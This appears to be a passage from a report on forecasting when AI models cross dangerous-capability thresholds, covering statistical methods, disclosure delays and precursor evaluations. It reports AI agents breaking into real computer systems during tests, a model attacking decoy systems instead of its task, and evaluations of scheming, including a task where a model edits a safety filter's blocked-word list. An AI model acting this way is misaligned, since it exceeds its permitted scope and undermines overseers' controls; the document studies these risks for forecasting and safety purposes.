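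Mowshowitz rejects outright another of Anthropic's negative findings, that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second threshold for autonomy. A few days before Anthropic made that decision, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. A forecaster can record the case as contested without settling the dispute, and run the forecast once with a crossing in November 2026 and once without.

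Developers also decide when to test and when to publish. In four of the five rows of the table, the recognition date is the day the company released the model, so the dates partly follow product schedules. The exception is GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI announced its suspicion while the model was still in development. Outside testers depend on the same schedules. SecureBio received access to Astra on 26 October, sent OpenAI its final report on 13 November, and published its findings on 2 December, 15 days after the release.

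### Recording onset as an interval

Nobody observes an onset directly, so its date is best recorded as a range from the last convincing negative result to the first positive one. Statisticians call such data *interval-censored*.

OpenAI's High threshold in AI self-improvement is a fairly clear example. OpenAI reported on 9 July 2026 that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached it, and on 17 November that GPT-6.2 Astra did, so the onset seems to fall within a window of 131 days. SecureBio got access to Astra on 26 October. The versions it tested shared one underlying model and differed in their safeguards, so the model very likely had its research abilities by that date, which narrows the window to 109 days.

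To use the interval, a forecaster asks how much probability a forecast placed inside it. Let F(t) be the forecast probability that the onset occurs by date t. A case with its last negative at L and its first positive at R then contributes

F(R) − F(L)

to the comparison between the forecast and the record. If a forecaster had given a 10% chance of onset by 9 July and a 45% chance by 26 October, the forecast assigned 35% to what happened. Entering the midpoint of the interval, around 1 September, as though it were the known date would be simpler, but it would make the record look more precise than it is.

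A precautionary designation does not firmly establish the latest date by which a capability appeared. For Anthropic's 2025 threshold, the last negative was Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, and the first "may have" was Claude Opus 4, released in May. Counting the designation as a crossing gives an interval of about three months. Otherwise, we know only that the onset came after February 2025, and the case contributes 1 − F(L). Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards at the same time as Opus 4, but that doesn't change either reading, because a negative for a weaker model cannot push the onset later when a stronger model may already have the capability.

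The lower end of an interval is less reliable than the upper end. One model that passes a sound test is enough to prove that the capability exists, but when a model fails, another may still have the capability. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 as High in cyber on 9 July and Astra as Critical 54 days later, on 1 September. Astra was probably in training by 9 July and may already have had the capability. The 54-day interval is therefore valid only if no system in existence in early July had reached the Critical threshold. A cautious forecaster would start the interval some months earlier and check whether the forecast changes much.

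### Models without a label

Untested models belong in the record as *unlabelled cases*, which may turn out to be positive or negative. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra until it can meet the company's safety standards, so outsiders have no release-day system card to take its ratings from. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it has released externally that meets the High threshold in AI self-improvement, so the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra may have met it earlier. Other such models probably exist. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, which draws on reporting by Axios, describes some unreleased models as far more capable than the public ones. Claude Mythos Preview is also unlabelled, but because Anthropic had no cyber threshold to judge it against.

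Treating unlabelled cases as negatives can badly distort the record. Suppose ten models exist. Two have crossed a threshold, three have convincingly failed to, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the other five have. Counting the five as negatives gives a share of 2 in 10, or 20%. Leaving them out gives 2 in 5, or 40%. The true share could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, depending on how many of the five have crossed the threshold.

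The 40% compromise could also be wrong in either direction. The tested models will include too many positives if developers look hardest at the models they worry about, but the published results will include too few if developers hold back the most worrying models and publish nothing about them. A forecaster who cannot tell which effect is larger should report the whole range.

### Incidents that become public months later

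In 2026, AI agents also got into real computer systems during tests and other work. UNIAN mentions Australia's health ministry and US government portals among the targets. These incidents are evidence of a capability, but they don't count as threshold crossings. Each intrusion shows only that a model could get into one system on one occasion, sometimes because somebody had set up the test environment badly. OpenAI states that Astra, the first model to reach Critical, had no part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

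The number of incidents also depends on how inclined models are to attack. After the break-in, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to it and added decoy targets, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of these tests. Astra never did, although it is the more capable attacker. Incidents could therefore become less frequent even as models become more capable of causing them.

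Incidents are still useful because they show what models can do outside a laboratory exercise, but the public often learns of them late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests dating back to April. An incident involving Google's Gemini in May and another involving the public health insurance programme Medicare in June both became public in September.

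On 1 August, a forecaster counting incidents since April would have found two. At least four had happened. The most recent months nearly always look too quiet in this way, because the slower disclosures have yet to arrive. Epidemiologists face the same problem when clinics report cases of a disease late, and they correct for it by dividing:

estimated incidents = incidents known so far / share of delays that have already elapsed

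The delays in the four cases were roughly zero, three, three and four months, so one in four ended within a month and three in four within three months. Suppose that a forecaster knows of three incidents from three months ago and two from last month. Dividing each count by the share of delays that would have ended by now gives 3 / 0.75 = 4 and 2 / 0.25 = 8. These corrected counts suggest that incidents have doubled, even though the raw counts fell.

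That result depends heavily on a single case. If two of the four delays had been short, the estimate for last month would be 2 / 0.5 = 4, and there would be no trend. The formula also fails when the count is zero, because the estimate is then zero whatever the share. If three incidents happened last month and each has a 25% chance of being public by now, there is a 42% chance that the forecaster has heard of none of them.

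A forecaster who measures delays only from disclosed cases will underestimate them. On 1 August, the known delays were a few days at Hugging Face and about three months at Anthropic, so half of all disclosures seemed to come within a month. A forecaster who knew of one incident from July would have estimated that 1 / 0.5 = 2 had occurred. With the Gemini and Medicare delays added in September, the same calculation gives 1 / 0.25 = 4, though nothing about July had changed. The August sample lacked the slow cases because they had not yet been disclosed, and the September sample has the same defect. If a company takes nine months to disclose an incident from May 2026, that delay will not enter the data until February 2027.

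Forecasters can partly correct for this by estimating the share of long delays only from incidents old enough to have had one. With four cases, this leaves very little data, and it doesn't account for incidents that companies never disclose. The forecaster has to assume what share of incidents those are and show how much the assumption changes the estimate. If one incident in five is never disclosed, the share disclosed within three months falls from 75% to 60%, and three known incidents imply a total of five instead of four.

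## Estimating a rate from a handful of cases

The simplest way to forecast from a record of past crossings is to assume that new ones will keep arriving at the same rate. Statisticians have formulas for estimating that rate from very few events, or even none. The formulas are easy to apply, but with so little data their error ranges are wide.

### No events, or very few

The *rule of three* covers an event that has never happened. After n independent trials without the event, the 95% upper limit on its probability per trial is about 3/n. To derive the rule, find the probability p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

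(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n. A tester who sees a model fail all 300 runs can therefore put its success rate below 1%. For ten failures in ten runs, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26%, while the approximation gives 30%. The approximation is good only above about 30 trials.

The rule also works for time. OpenAI has never rated a model Critical in biology, and about 20 months have passed since it set its current thresholds in April 2025. The upper limit on the rate is therefore 3/20, or 0.15 crossings a month. At that rate, the chance of a crossing within six months would be 59%, so the absence of crossings so far is weak evidence that one won't happen soon.

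An upper limit is not a forecast. Laplace's *rule of succession* gives a single probability that the next trial succeeds, after s successes in n trials:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data. After ten failures in ten runs, the estimated chance of success on the next run is 1/12, or about 8%.

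When Laplace's rule is applied to a period of time, the answer depends on how the forecaster divides that period into trials. If the 20 months without a Critical rating in biology count as one trial, the chance of a crossing in the next 20 months is 1/3. If they count as 20 monthly trials, the chance is 49%.

A *Poisson* model avoids this problem because it treats events as arriving at some average rate per month, at any moment. The forecaster describes the initial uncertainty about that rate with a gamma distribution, whose two numbers, a and b, act like a earlier events in b earlier months. After k real events in T months:

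estimated rate = (a + k) / (b + T)

chance of at least one event in the next t months = 1 − [(b + T) / (b + T + t)]ᵃ⁺ᵏ

The second formula averages over all the rates that are plausible given the record. A common starting point is the *Jeffreys prior*, with a = ½ and b = 0, which adds half an event and no time to the record, so the estimate depends mostly on the real data.

### OpenAI's crossings as an example

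The estimates in this paragraph are this report's own calculations, not published figures. In the 18 months from April 2025 to October 2026, OpenAI placed models past three thresholds for the first time: High in biology, High in cyber and Critical in cyber. With a Jeffreys prior, the estimated rate is 3.5/18, or 0.19 crossings a month. The 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.44 a month, or from one crossing every 21 months to one about every two months. The chance of another crossing within six months is 1 − (18/24)^3.5, or 63%.

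Another crossing came on 17 November, when OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating in AI self-improvement. Four crossings in 20 months give an estimated rate of about 0.23 a month, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.48, and a 69% chance of another within six months. This is a rate of announcements, because the dates record when each crossing was recognized. The capabilities themselves may have emerged in a different pattern.

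The interval reflects only the small count. Reasonable changes to the assumptions also move the result a long way:

| Calculation | Chance of another within six months |
|---|---|
| Four crossings in 20 months | 69% |
| GPT-6 Cyber counts as a fifth | 76% |
| The record starts in December 2023 | 50% |
| The four crossings reflect two independent advances | 48% |
| Only the two uncrossed thresholds can produce another | 44% |

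GPT-6 Cyber is a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI released it to a few vetted customers on 5 November with a Critical rating, while its predecessor was rated High, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Astra had already reached Critical, so GPT-6 Cyber counts as another case only if the forecast is about how often OpenAI releases Critical models.

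The estimate assumes that the definitions of the thresholds stay the same. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. Starting the count then adds 16 months without a crossing and lowers the estimated chance to 50%, but some of the thresholds were different at that time. The rewrite that Constantin reported could change the thresholds again and make the 20-month record outdated too.

The four crossings may not be independent. A model that is better at programming is likely to be better at both cyberattacks and AI research, so one advance can produce several crossings. If the four reflect only two independent advances, the chance of another advance within six months is 48%.

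Two of the four crossings came in the first ten months and two in the second ten, which is only weak evidence that the rate was constant. If the true rate had doubled halfway through, there would still have been a 41% chance of seeing no increase in crossings. The rate of announcements can also fall while capabilities keep improving, because most announcements come with a release and OpenAI's stricter safety requirements slow releases.

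The Poisson model also assumes that the supply of events never runs out. OpenAI's framework has six thresholds, and only Critical in biology and Critical in AI self-improvement remain uncrossed. We can allow for this by counting the months that each threshold spent uncrossed: 3 + 10 + 16 + 19 + 20 + 20 = 88. The rate is then 4.5/88, or about 0.05 crossings per threshold per month. Two thresholds over six months add 12 threshold-months, so the chance of at least one crossing in that time is 1 − (88/100)^4.5, or 44%. Even that may be too high, because both remaining thresholds are at the harder level.

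### Adding predictors

A rate based only on counts ignores everything else that forecasters know about the models. They might want to know whether crossings become more likely with more computing power or a higher benchmark score. The standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes is *logistic regression*, which gives the probability of an event as

π = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x))

Here x is the predictor, β₁ is the strength of its effect, and β₀ sets the overall level. The usual fitting method, *maximum likelihood*, picks the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable.

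Logistic regression underestimates the probability of events when there are few of them in the data. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, explain why with an example of five events and a great many non-events, where events are more likely when a variable x is higher. There are enough non-events to estimate how high x can go without an event, but five events are too few to estimate how low x can be when one occurs, because the lowest of five values will usually be well above the lowest possible. The fitted boundary between events and non-events is therefore too high, which makes the estimated probabilities too low.

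For the simple case in which the effect of x is already known, they give an approximate formula for the error in β₀:

bias ≈ (π̄ − 0.5) / [nπ̄(1 − π̄)]

Here n is the number of observations and π̄ is the average probability of an event. Since nπ̄ is the expected number of events, the bias for rare events is roughly −1 divided by twice that number. With five events the bias is about −0.1, which makes the estimated odds about 10% too low, but with 200 events it is negligible.

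Adding thousands of observations without events does little to improve the estimate. *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* (Allison, 2012) illustrates this with three samples in which 2% of cases are events. A sample of 1,000 with 20 events is a problem, one of 10,000 with 200 may be fine, and one of 100,000 with 2,000 poses no problem.

The errors get bigger when the effect of x must also be estimated from the data. King and Zeng simulated data in which 2.8% of observations were events and raising x from −1 to 1 multiplied the risk by about seven. With 500 observations, or about 14 events, the standard and corrected estimates of that increase differed by an average of 128 percentage points. With 2,000 observations, the average difference was 28 points.

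King and Zeng's correction has two steps. They estimate the bias in the coefficients and subtract it. They then adjust the probability for the uncertainty that remains, by adding

(0.5 − π) × π × (1 − π) × V

where V is the variance of the estimated log-odds. If π is 5% and V is 1, the adjustment adds about 2 percentage points. It raises small probabilities because, near zero, there is more room to be wrong upwards than downwards.

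In 1993 the statistician David Firth proposed another solution, which is especially useful for AI. Suppose every model above some benchmark score has crossed a threshold and no model below it has. Maximum likelihood then gives no finite estimate of the score's effect, and the fitted probability jumps from 0 to 100% at the boundary. Firth's method adds a penalty based on the Jeffreys prior, which keeps the estimates finite. With no predictors, it estimates the probability of success as (s + ½)/(n + 1), where s is the number of successes in n runs, so ten failures in ten runs give an estimate of 4.5% instead of zero.

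According to the University of Warwick's page for Firth's software, the bias of his estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/n², compared with 1/n for the usual method. King and Zeng compared his method with theirs and found that the answers almost always differed by less than half a percent. Rainey and McCaskey (2021), in *Estimating logit models with small samples*, also recommend Firth's method, because the usual one tends to exaggerate the effects of predictors in small samples. None of these methods adds information, so a corrected estimate from five cases is still very uncertain, though less biased.

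### Why five cases cannot support five predictors

A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events for each predictor. Anthropic and OpenAI had declared five crossings by early December, which by that standard is too few for even one predictor.

With too many predictors, a model can fit pure noise. If ten AI systems each have five meaningless measurements, and a coin toss decides whether each system "crossed", there is a 75% chance that some combination of the measurements separates the two groups perfectly. A model using that combination would fit all ten cases but predict the next one no better than chance.

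Trying many predictors one at a time leads to the same problem. Suppose five of ten systems have crossed a threshold. An irrelevant benchmark has a 1 in 126 chance of ranking those five all above or all below the other five. A forecaster who tries 100 such benchmarks, all unrelated to each other, has a 55% chance of finding at least one that separates the groups.

AI adds a difficulty, because almost everything in the field has risen together. Training budgets, benchmark scores, company revenues and data-centre capacity were all higher when the later models crossed their thresholds. Any of these would separate early models from late ones, and a forecaster can't tell from five cases which one matters. The forecaster should choose one predictor in advance, for reasons that don't depend on those cases.

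### Choosing negatives and borrowing from other domains

To save effort, King and Zeng recommend collecting every event but only a random sample of non-events, which is called a *case-control* design. Each extra non-event is worth less once non-events outnumber events, so they rarely see a reason to collect more than two to five times as many non-events as events. In their data on pairs of countries, only 1,042 of 303,814 observations were wars, and sampling could save up to 99% of the variable cost of collecting data. For AI, this could mean carefully retesting 15 older models instead of 100.

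The sample then contains far too many positives, and the forecaster has to correct β₀ by subtracting

ln{[(1 − τ)/τ] × [ȳ/(1 − ȳ)]}

where τ is the share of positives in the whole population and ȳ is their share in the sample. If five models out of 100 have crossed and the sample contains those five and 15 others, the correction is about 1.85. A model with an apparent 50% chance then has a true chance of about 14%.

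The positives and negatives must also come from comparable sources. King and Zeng warn against comparing cancer patients from a hospital with healthy people from the general population, because the two groups also differ in whether they sought medical care. Developers probably tested models they suspected of being dangerous more thoroughly than other models. If the negatives had only quick tests, a regression could predict which models were tested thoroughly instead of which have dangerous capabilities.

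*Pooling* uses crossings in one domain to help estimate the rate in another. OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology had no crossings in 20 months, which gives a 12% chance of a crossing within six months under a Jeffreys prior. If all six OpenAI thresholds share one rate, the estimate rises to 26%. Giving the other five thresholds half weight makes it 23%.

A *hierarchical model* estimates how much weight each domain's estimate should give to cases from other domains. It treats each domain's rate as a draw from a common distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution along with the rates. If the spread is wide, each estimate should rely mostly on its own domain. With only three domains and four crossings, the data barely constrain the spread, so its estimate depends largely on the forecaster's assumptions. Forecasters have good reason to assume a wide spread, because a biological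 attack requires materials and laboratory work that a cyberattack does not.

### What conflict forecasters achieved with 117 cases

The Political Instability Task Force, a research group with CIA funding, had a longer record to forecast from. Its 2010 paper, *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, covers civil wars, collapses of democracy and similar crises. They identified 141 episodes in about 7,500 country-years between 1955 and 2003, and had usable data from two years before the start of 117 of them.

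They matched each of the 117 onsets with three stable countries from the same region and year, giving 351 controls. The model needed only four predictors: the type of government, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against minorities. It classified about 80% of both onsets and controls correctly two years ahead. According to slides from the political forecasting firm Parus Analytics, the task force has collected about 2,700 variables, but only a few turned out to be important.

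Even 117 cases left large uncertainties. The model's strongest warning sign was a partial democracy with bitterly divided factions. The odds of instability in such a country were about 37 times those in a full autocracy, with a 95% interval from 13.5 to 101.

Goldstone and colleagues also tested the model on almost all countries from 1995 to 2004, estimating its coefficients each year only from earlier data. Of 21 onsets, 18 occurred in the fifth of countries that the model ranked most at risk. But another 233 country-years in that group stayed stable, so only 7% of the warnings preceded an onset, though that was still about four times the average risk.

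The test was not fully independent, because the researchers had chosen the four predictors using data up to 2003. Only four of the 21 onsets were new to them, and the model placed three of those in the top fifth. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) later found that the model's predictive power had peaked in exactly the period that Goldstone and colleagues used for the test. The model performed relatively poorly in more recent years, and the Arab uprisings did not fully explain the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

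### Studying only the systems that collapsed

Ecologists have a similar problem when they look for warning signs that a lake or animal population is about to collapse. In theory, a system approaching a tipping point recovers more slowly from disturbances, so its fluctuations should get larger and successive measurements should become more alike. Researchers often test these signs on historical collapses.

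Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed how studying only cases that ended in collapse can mislead. They simulated an animal population under constant conditions, with no approaching tipping point. In 266 runs, the population collapsed by chance. The supposed warning signs appeared more often just before those collapses than in the model's runs as a whole.

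This happens because a population collapses by chance only after several bad steps in quick succession. Those steps make successive measurements look alike and increase the variation, even though the underlying system has not changed. A method that fitted an explicit model of an approaching tipping point raised no false alarms in the 266 cases, though Boettiger and Hastings do not claim that it is immune to the bias.

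The prosecutor's fallacy in the title of their paper is to reason that, because the evidence would be unlikely if the suspect were innocent, the suspect is unlikely to be innocent. Forecasters can similarly confuse the two probabilities. Suppose that a jump in exploit scores precedes 80% of threshold crossings but also occurs in 20% of models that do not cross. If 5% of models cross, a model whose scores jump has only a 17% chance of crossing. A forecaster who studies only the models that crossed can estimate the 80% but not the 17%. The remedy is to test every model in the same way, including those nobody suspected.

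### When capability keeps rising

Some of these lessons apply directly to AI. Forecasters should count events instead of observations, use very few predictors, include cases where the event did not occur, and expect a relationship that held in one period to weaken in the next.

The matched controls are much harder to copy. Goldstone and colleagues required each control country to remain stable for four years after the year they studied. Leading AI companies have crossed several of their first thresholds less than four years after writing them. A company that has not crossed a threshold today may be only a few months behind, so it is a poor control. Matching companies by date would also remove the effect of general progress, which a forecaster most needs to measure.

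Countries can return to stability and become unstable again, so researchers can estimate a rate over decades. An AI capability threshold is first crossed only once, and if progress continues, the main question is when. Suppose a model's score rises by exactly one point a month and the threshold is 25 points above the starting level. After 20 months without a crossing, the rule of three puts the monthly risk at no more than 15%, and Laplace's rule gives a 5% chance for the next month. But the score is certain to reach the threshold in five months, so the chance of a crossing next month is zero.

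A reliable measure of progress, where one exists, should therefore carry more weight than a count of past crossings. The count is still a useful check. If a forecaster's trend implies only a 5% chance of another OpenAI crossing within six months, while the counts give 44% to 76%, the forecaster should be able to explain why they expect crossings to slow.

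## Early signs: easier tests, smaller models and rare outputs

To estimate how close the next model is to a threshold, forecasters have to measure existing models, because a count of past crossings gives no information about this. They can test for easier abilities that should come first, use small models to predict what larger ones will do, or look for dangerous outputs that a model produces very rarely.

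### Easier abilities that should come first

A *precursor evaluation* tests for an easier ability that should appear before the dangerous one. A developer worried about attacks on company networks might first check whether a model can exploit a single known flaw. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, describes the ideal precursor in *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) as a "but for" skill, without which the dangerous action would be impossible. It proposes arranging such skills on a scale that ends at unacceptable risk and using them to trigger companies' safety commitments.

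Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out the assumptions behind this approach, including that a model must gain the precursor ability before the dangerous one. A model that gains the dangerous ability by another route may still fail the precursor test. Some orderings are fairly safe to assume, since a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But Barnett and Thiergart know of no good general method for establishing which ability will come first. The same improvement may also produce both abilities at once.

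Testers also have to elicit the precursor properly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cyber test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The first result would not have triggered a developer's alert set at 50%.

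Finally, the precursor has to appear early enough for a test to catch it before the dangerous ability appears. Suppose the dangerous ability takes three times as much training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) as the precursor, and the developer tests after every fourfold increase. If the precursor appears soon after one test, the dangerous ability can appear before the next. The chance of this is 21% if the precursor is equally likely to appear at any point between tests on a logarithmic scale. Testing after every doubling would catch the precursor in time if the gap really is threefold, but nobody has a reliable way to measure such a gap in advance.

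### How Apollo Research's own precursors did

In May 2024, Apollo Research built precursor evaluations for *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. Some tested whether a model could reason about itself. In one task, the model had to write an email containing a word that a safety filter blocked, which required noticing the filter and editing its list of forbidden words. Others tested whether the model could keep track of what someone else knows. In December 2024, Apollo published evaluations that test for scheming directly.

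This let researchers check whether the precursors would have given a useful warning. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) reports results for 22 models, each tested 100 times on every evaluation. Every task had an easy, a medium and a hard version, with fewer hints or weaker prompting in each harder version.

Scores on the precursors had a correlation of 0.816 with a measure of the models' general capability, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation for the scheming evaluations was 0.412, which was not statistically significant. With only 22 models, the 95% intervals run from about 0.60 to 0.92 for the precursors and from about zero to 0.71 for scheming, so the true difference between the correlations could be small. The strong correlation for the precursors suggests that they may have measured mostly general ability.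 If so, an ordinary benchmark would have given much the same signal.

Apollo Research then tested the precursors as an alarm, using two thresholds: a precursor score that triggers the alarm and a scheming score that counts as dangerous. The alarm misses a model that reaches the dangerous score without triggering it. The researchers tried ten values for each threshold, or 100 pairs, at each level of difficulty. Some pairs produced few misses, but often only because it was almost trivially true that models below the first threshold would stay below the second, as when a model had to score above 0.85 on scheming to count as dangerous. Many of the more useful pairs produced misses. The researchers judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

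The easy versions were somewhat useful predictors, but the hard ones were useless or misleading. Many of the hard precursors depended on one unexpected insight. Without a hint, a model doing the email task has to suspect that something is altering its output, which almost never happens in normal work. Even very capable models often failed to check and scored zero. This made the precursor harder than the ability it was meant to precede, so a low score could have reassured a developer whose model could already scheme.

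This is a small research note, and Apollo Research warns against drawing broad conclusions from it. The scheming evaluations also measure both the ability and the inclination to scheme. A model that could scheme but does not gets a low score, which weakens the link between scores and any precursor of the ability. Precursors may predict results better in cyber, where a tester can instruct the model to attack.

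Apollo Research recommends trying to build a direct test of the dangerous ability before settling for a precursor. This is practical for much of cyber, where testers can build a simulated network. In biology, a direct test would often be unsafe or illegal, so forecasters will have to keep using precursors there, even though biology is the field where precursors are hardest to check.

### Predicting human uplift from benchmark scores

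For misuse, the danger depends on how much a model helps people. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define *uplift* as a ratio:

U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

They recommend comparing people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. The second group shows whether the people contribute anything or merely pass on the model's answers. Such trials can take months, by which time a developer may have released a newer model. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose estimating uplift for new models with a regression:

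U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is the change in uplift associated with a one-point change in that score. For biology, the benchmarks might cover following instructions and graduate-level exams. For cyber, they might cover programming and writing exploits. Developers would run new human trials as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift exceeded a preset limit.

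There is far too little data to fit this regression. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, and only five have an uplift ratio. Four don't give a sample size, and only one has public data. The longest series on a single task covers three models, and a regression with two benchmarks and a constant would fit any three results perfectly.

The existing results also vary a lot. The study published with Claude 3.7 Sonnet found an uplift of 2.1 on drafting plans to acquire a bioweapon, while a later study of similar work found 1.5 for the same model. That difference is larger than some of those Anthropic later measured between successive models.

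A usable regression would need trials with the same task and similar participants across perhaps a dozen or more models, including weak ones. The trials would also have to be large. Vaccaro and colleagues want each trial to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold gain. But a trial large enough for that may be much too small to distinguish a 1.8-fold gain from a 2.0-fold gain, and the regression depends on differences of that size.

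The ratio U is also infinite if people can't do the task at all without the model, because the denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues sensibly treat this as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny, but a regression can't use infinite values. A forecaster could instead model the difference in success rates between the two groups.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

These methods need a signal that changes before the dangerous ability appears. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases that seemed to have no such signal. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it.

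On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. LaMDA, a Google model, needed about five times as much compute to show the same improvement. On a test of what words mean in context, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later did well with about eight times the compute and no major change of design. A forecaster who had accepted the developers' explanation would have wrongly predicted that larger models of the same design would also fail.

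*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that these sudden jumps in ability as models grow come from the researcher's choice of metric. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. When the three researchers scored addition problems by the number of digits a model got right, performance rose gradually with model size, Quanta Magazine reported.

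A task with ten steps shows how this works. Suppose a model must get every step right, the steps are independent, and each new generation of models halves the error rate per step:

| Generation | Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 80% | 11% |
| 3 | 90% | 35% |
| 4 | 95% | 60% |

On a test with 50 such tasks, the first generation would most likely complete none, and the third would complete 17 or 18. A forecaster who had measured accuracy per step in the first two generations could have predicted the third's result, even though the ability seems to appear suddenly.

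Longer tasks make the jump steeper. With 32 steps, raising accuracy per step from 90% to 98% raises the chance of finishing from 3% to 52%. In the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, the average number of steps completed, a smoother measure than the completion rate, showed progress before any model had finished the attack. But GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had the same average, although Mythos Preview finished three times as often. That difference may be due to chance, or the average may miss something about the hardest steps.

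Wei and colleagues had already considered the metric as an explanation. On six of their tasks, the probability models assigned to the correct answers rose even while their accuracy stayed near chance. But they thought the metric was at best a partial explanation, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where partial credit is not an issue. Later work found jumps on two standard benchmarks even with a continuous metric. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that metrics or mixtures of tasks partly explain many jumps, while others are real transitions.

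Who is right about the cause matters less for early warning. An attacker who completes nine steps out of ten may do no harm, so the all-or-nothing measure is often the relevant one. A smooth measure helps if the forecaster knows how it translates into success on the whole task and can find it before the jump, which is much harder than finding one afterwards.

Researchers have made some progress on measuring small improvements. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a 2024 method that can detect very low success rates and predict how they will change in larger models. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts is ahead of one that succeeds once in a million, although both would score zero on an ordinary test. The same paper cites DataDecide, a study of 25 sets of training data, in which continuous metrics made results on five benchmarks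 more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the full computing budget. But choosing between sets of training data, as DataDecide did, is easier than predicting when a new ability will arrive.

### Fine-tuning small models to predict large ones

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to predict when an ability will emerge, using models that still perform at chance. Fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models show the ability than otherwise would, and more training examples extend this to even weaker models. The researchers measured this shift and used it to estimate how capable a model must be to show the ability without fine-tuning.

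They describe performance with a flat line that bends upwards:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, so stronger models have a lower L. B is the score before the ability appears, and A is how quickly the score rises afterwards. E is the loss at which the ability emerges. It depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

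E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers take versions of a small model saved at different points in its training and fine-tune each on different amounts of data. They fit A, B, C, k and α to the results. Then they reduce D, the amount of fine-tuning data, to the handful of examples that a user might put in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is the forecast of when a model will have the ability without fine-tuning.

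Snell and colleagues fitted the curve using only models with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and checked it against models with 7 billion and 13 billion. The forecasts came close to the true point of emergence on all four benchmarks. To see how early the method would have worked, they then removed the strongest of the small models from the data. The method could predict emergence 4.3 times ahead in training compute on MMLU, a broad exam, and 3.9 times ahead on school mathematics problems. On tests of grammar and common sense, the figures were only 2.3 and 1.9 times. On the mathematics problems, one forecast failed between two that succeeded.

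These ranges are short compared with the time it takes to build safeguards. If compute grew as fast as training costs, about 3.5-fold a year, a factor of four in compute would give about 13 months' warning, and a factor of 1.9 about six. The warning would be shorter in practice because a dollar also buys more computing each year. Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI had predicted performance across a 1,000-fold increase in compute, though only for abilities that had already begun to emerge.

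They also tried a harder programming benchmark, on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of problems. They predicted that the ability would most likely emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger model of the same kind to test this prediction.

The method is harder to apply to dangerous abilities because it needs examples of the dangerous task to train on, and fine-tuning on them might create the model the developer wants to avoid. There are no examples of attacks that no human has yet devised. Snell and colleagues also suspect that fine-tuning may work less well when an agent has to combine many skills.

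A successful experiment could also mean that the warning is already too late. Fine-tuning is part of elicitation, so if a small model can do the dangerous task after fine-tuning, anyone who can fine-tune that model already has the capability. The forecast then applies only to people who use the model without fine-tuning it. If anyone can download the model, the date that matters is the earlier one, when it can first do the task with fine-tuning.

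More recently, researchers have looked for signs inside the model while it trains. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models with identical settings and studied *induction*, the ability to recognise a repeated pattern and continue it. Induction depends on a simpler component that looks back at the previous word or word fragment. The order in which the models formed this component almost perfectly predicted the order in which they acquired induction. The component typically formed earlier than induction by about 15% of the training run.

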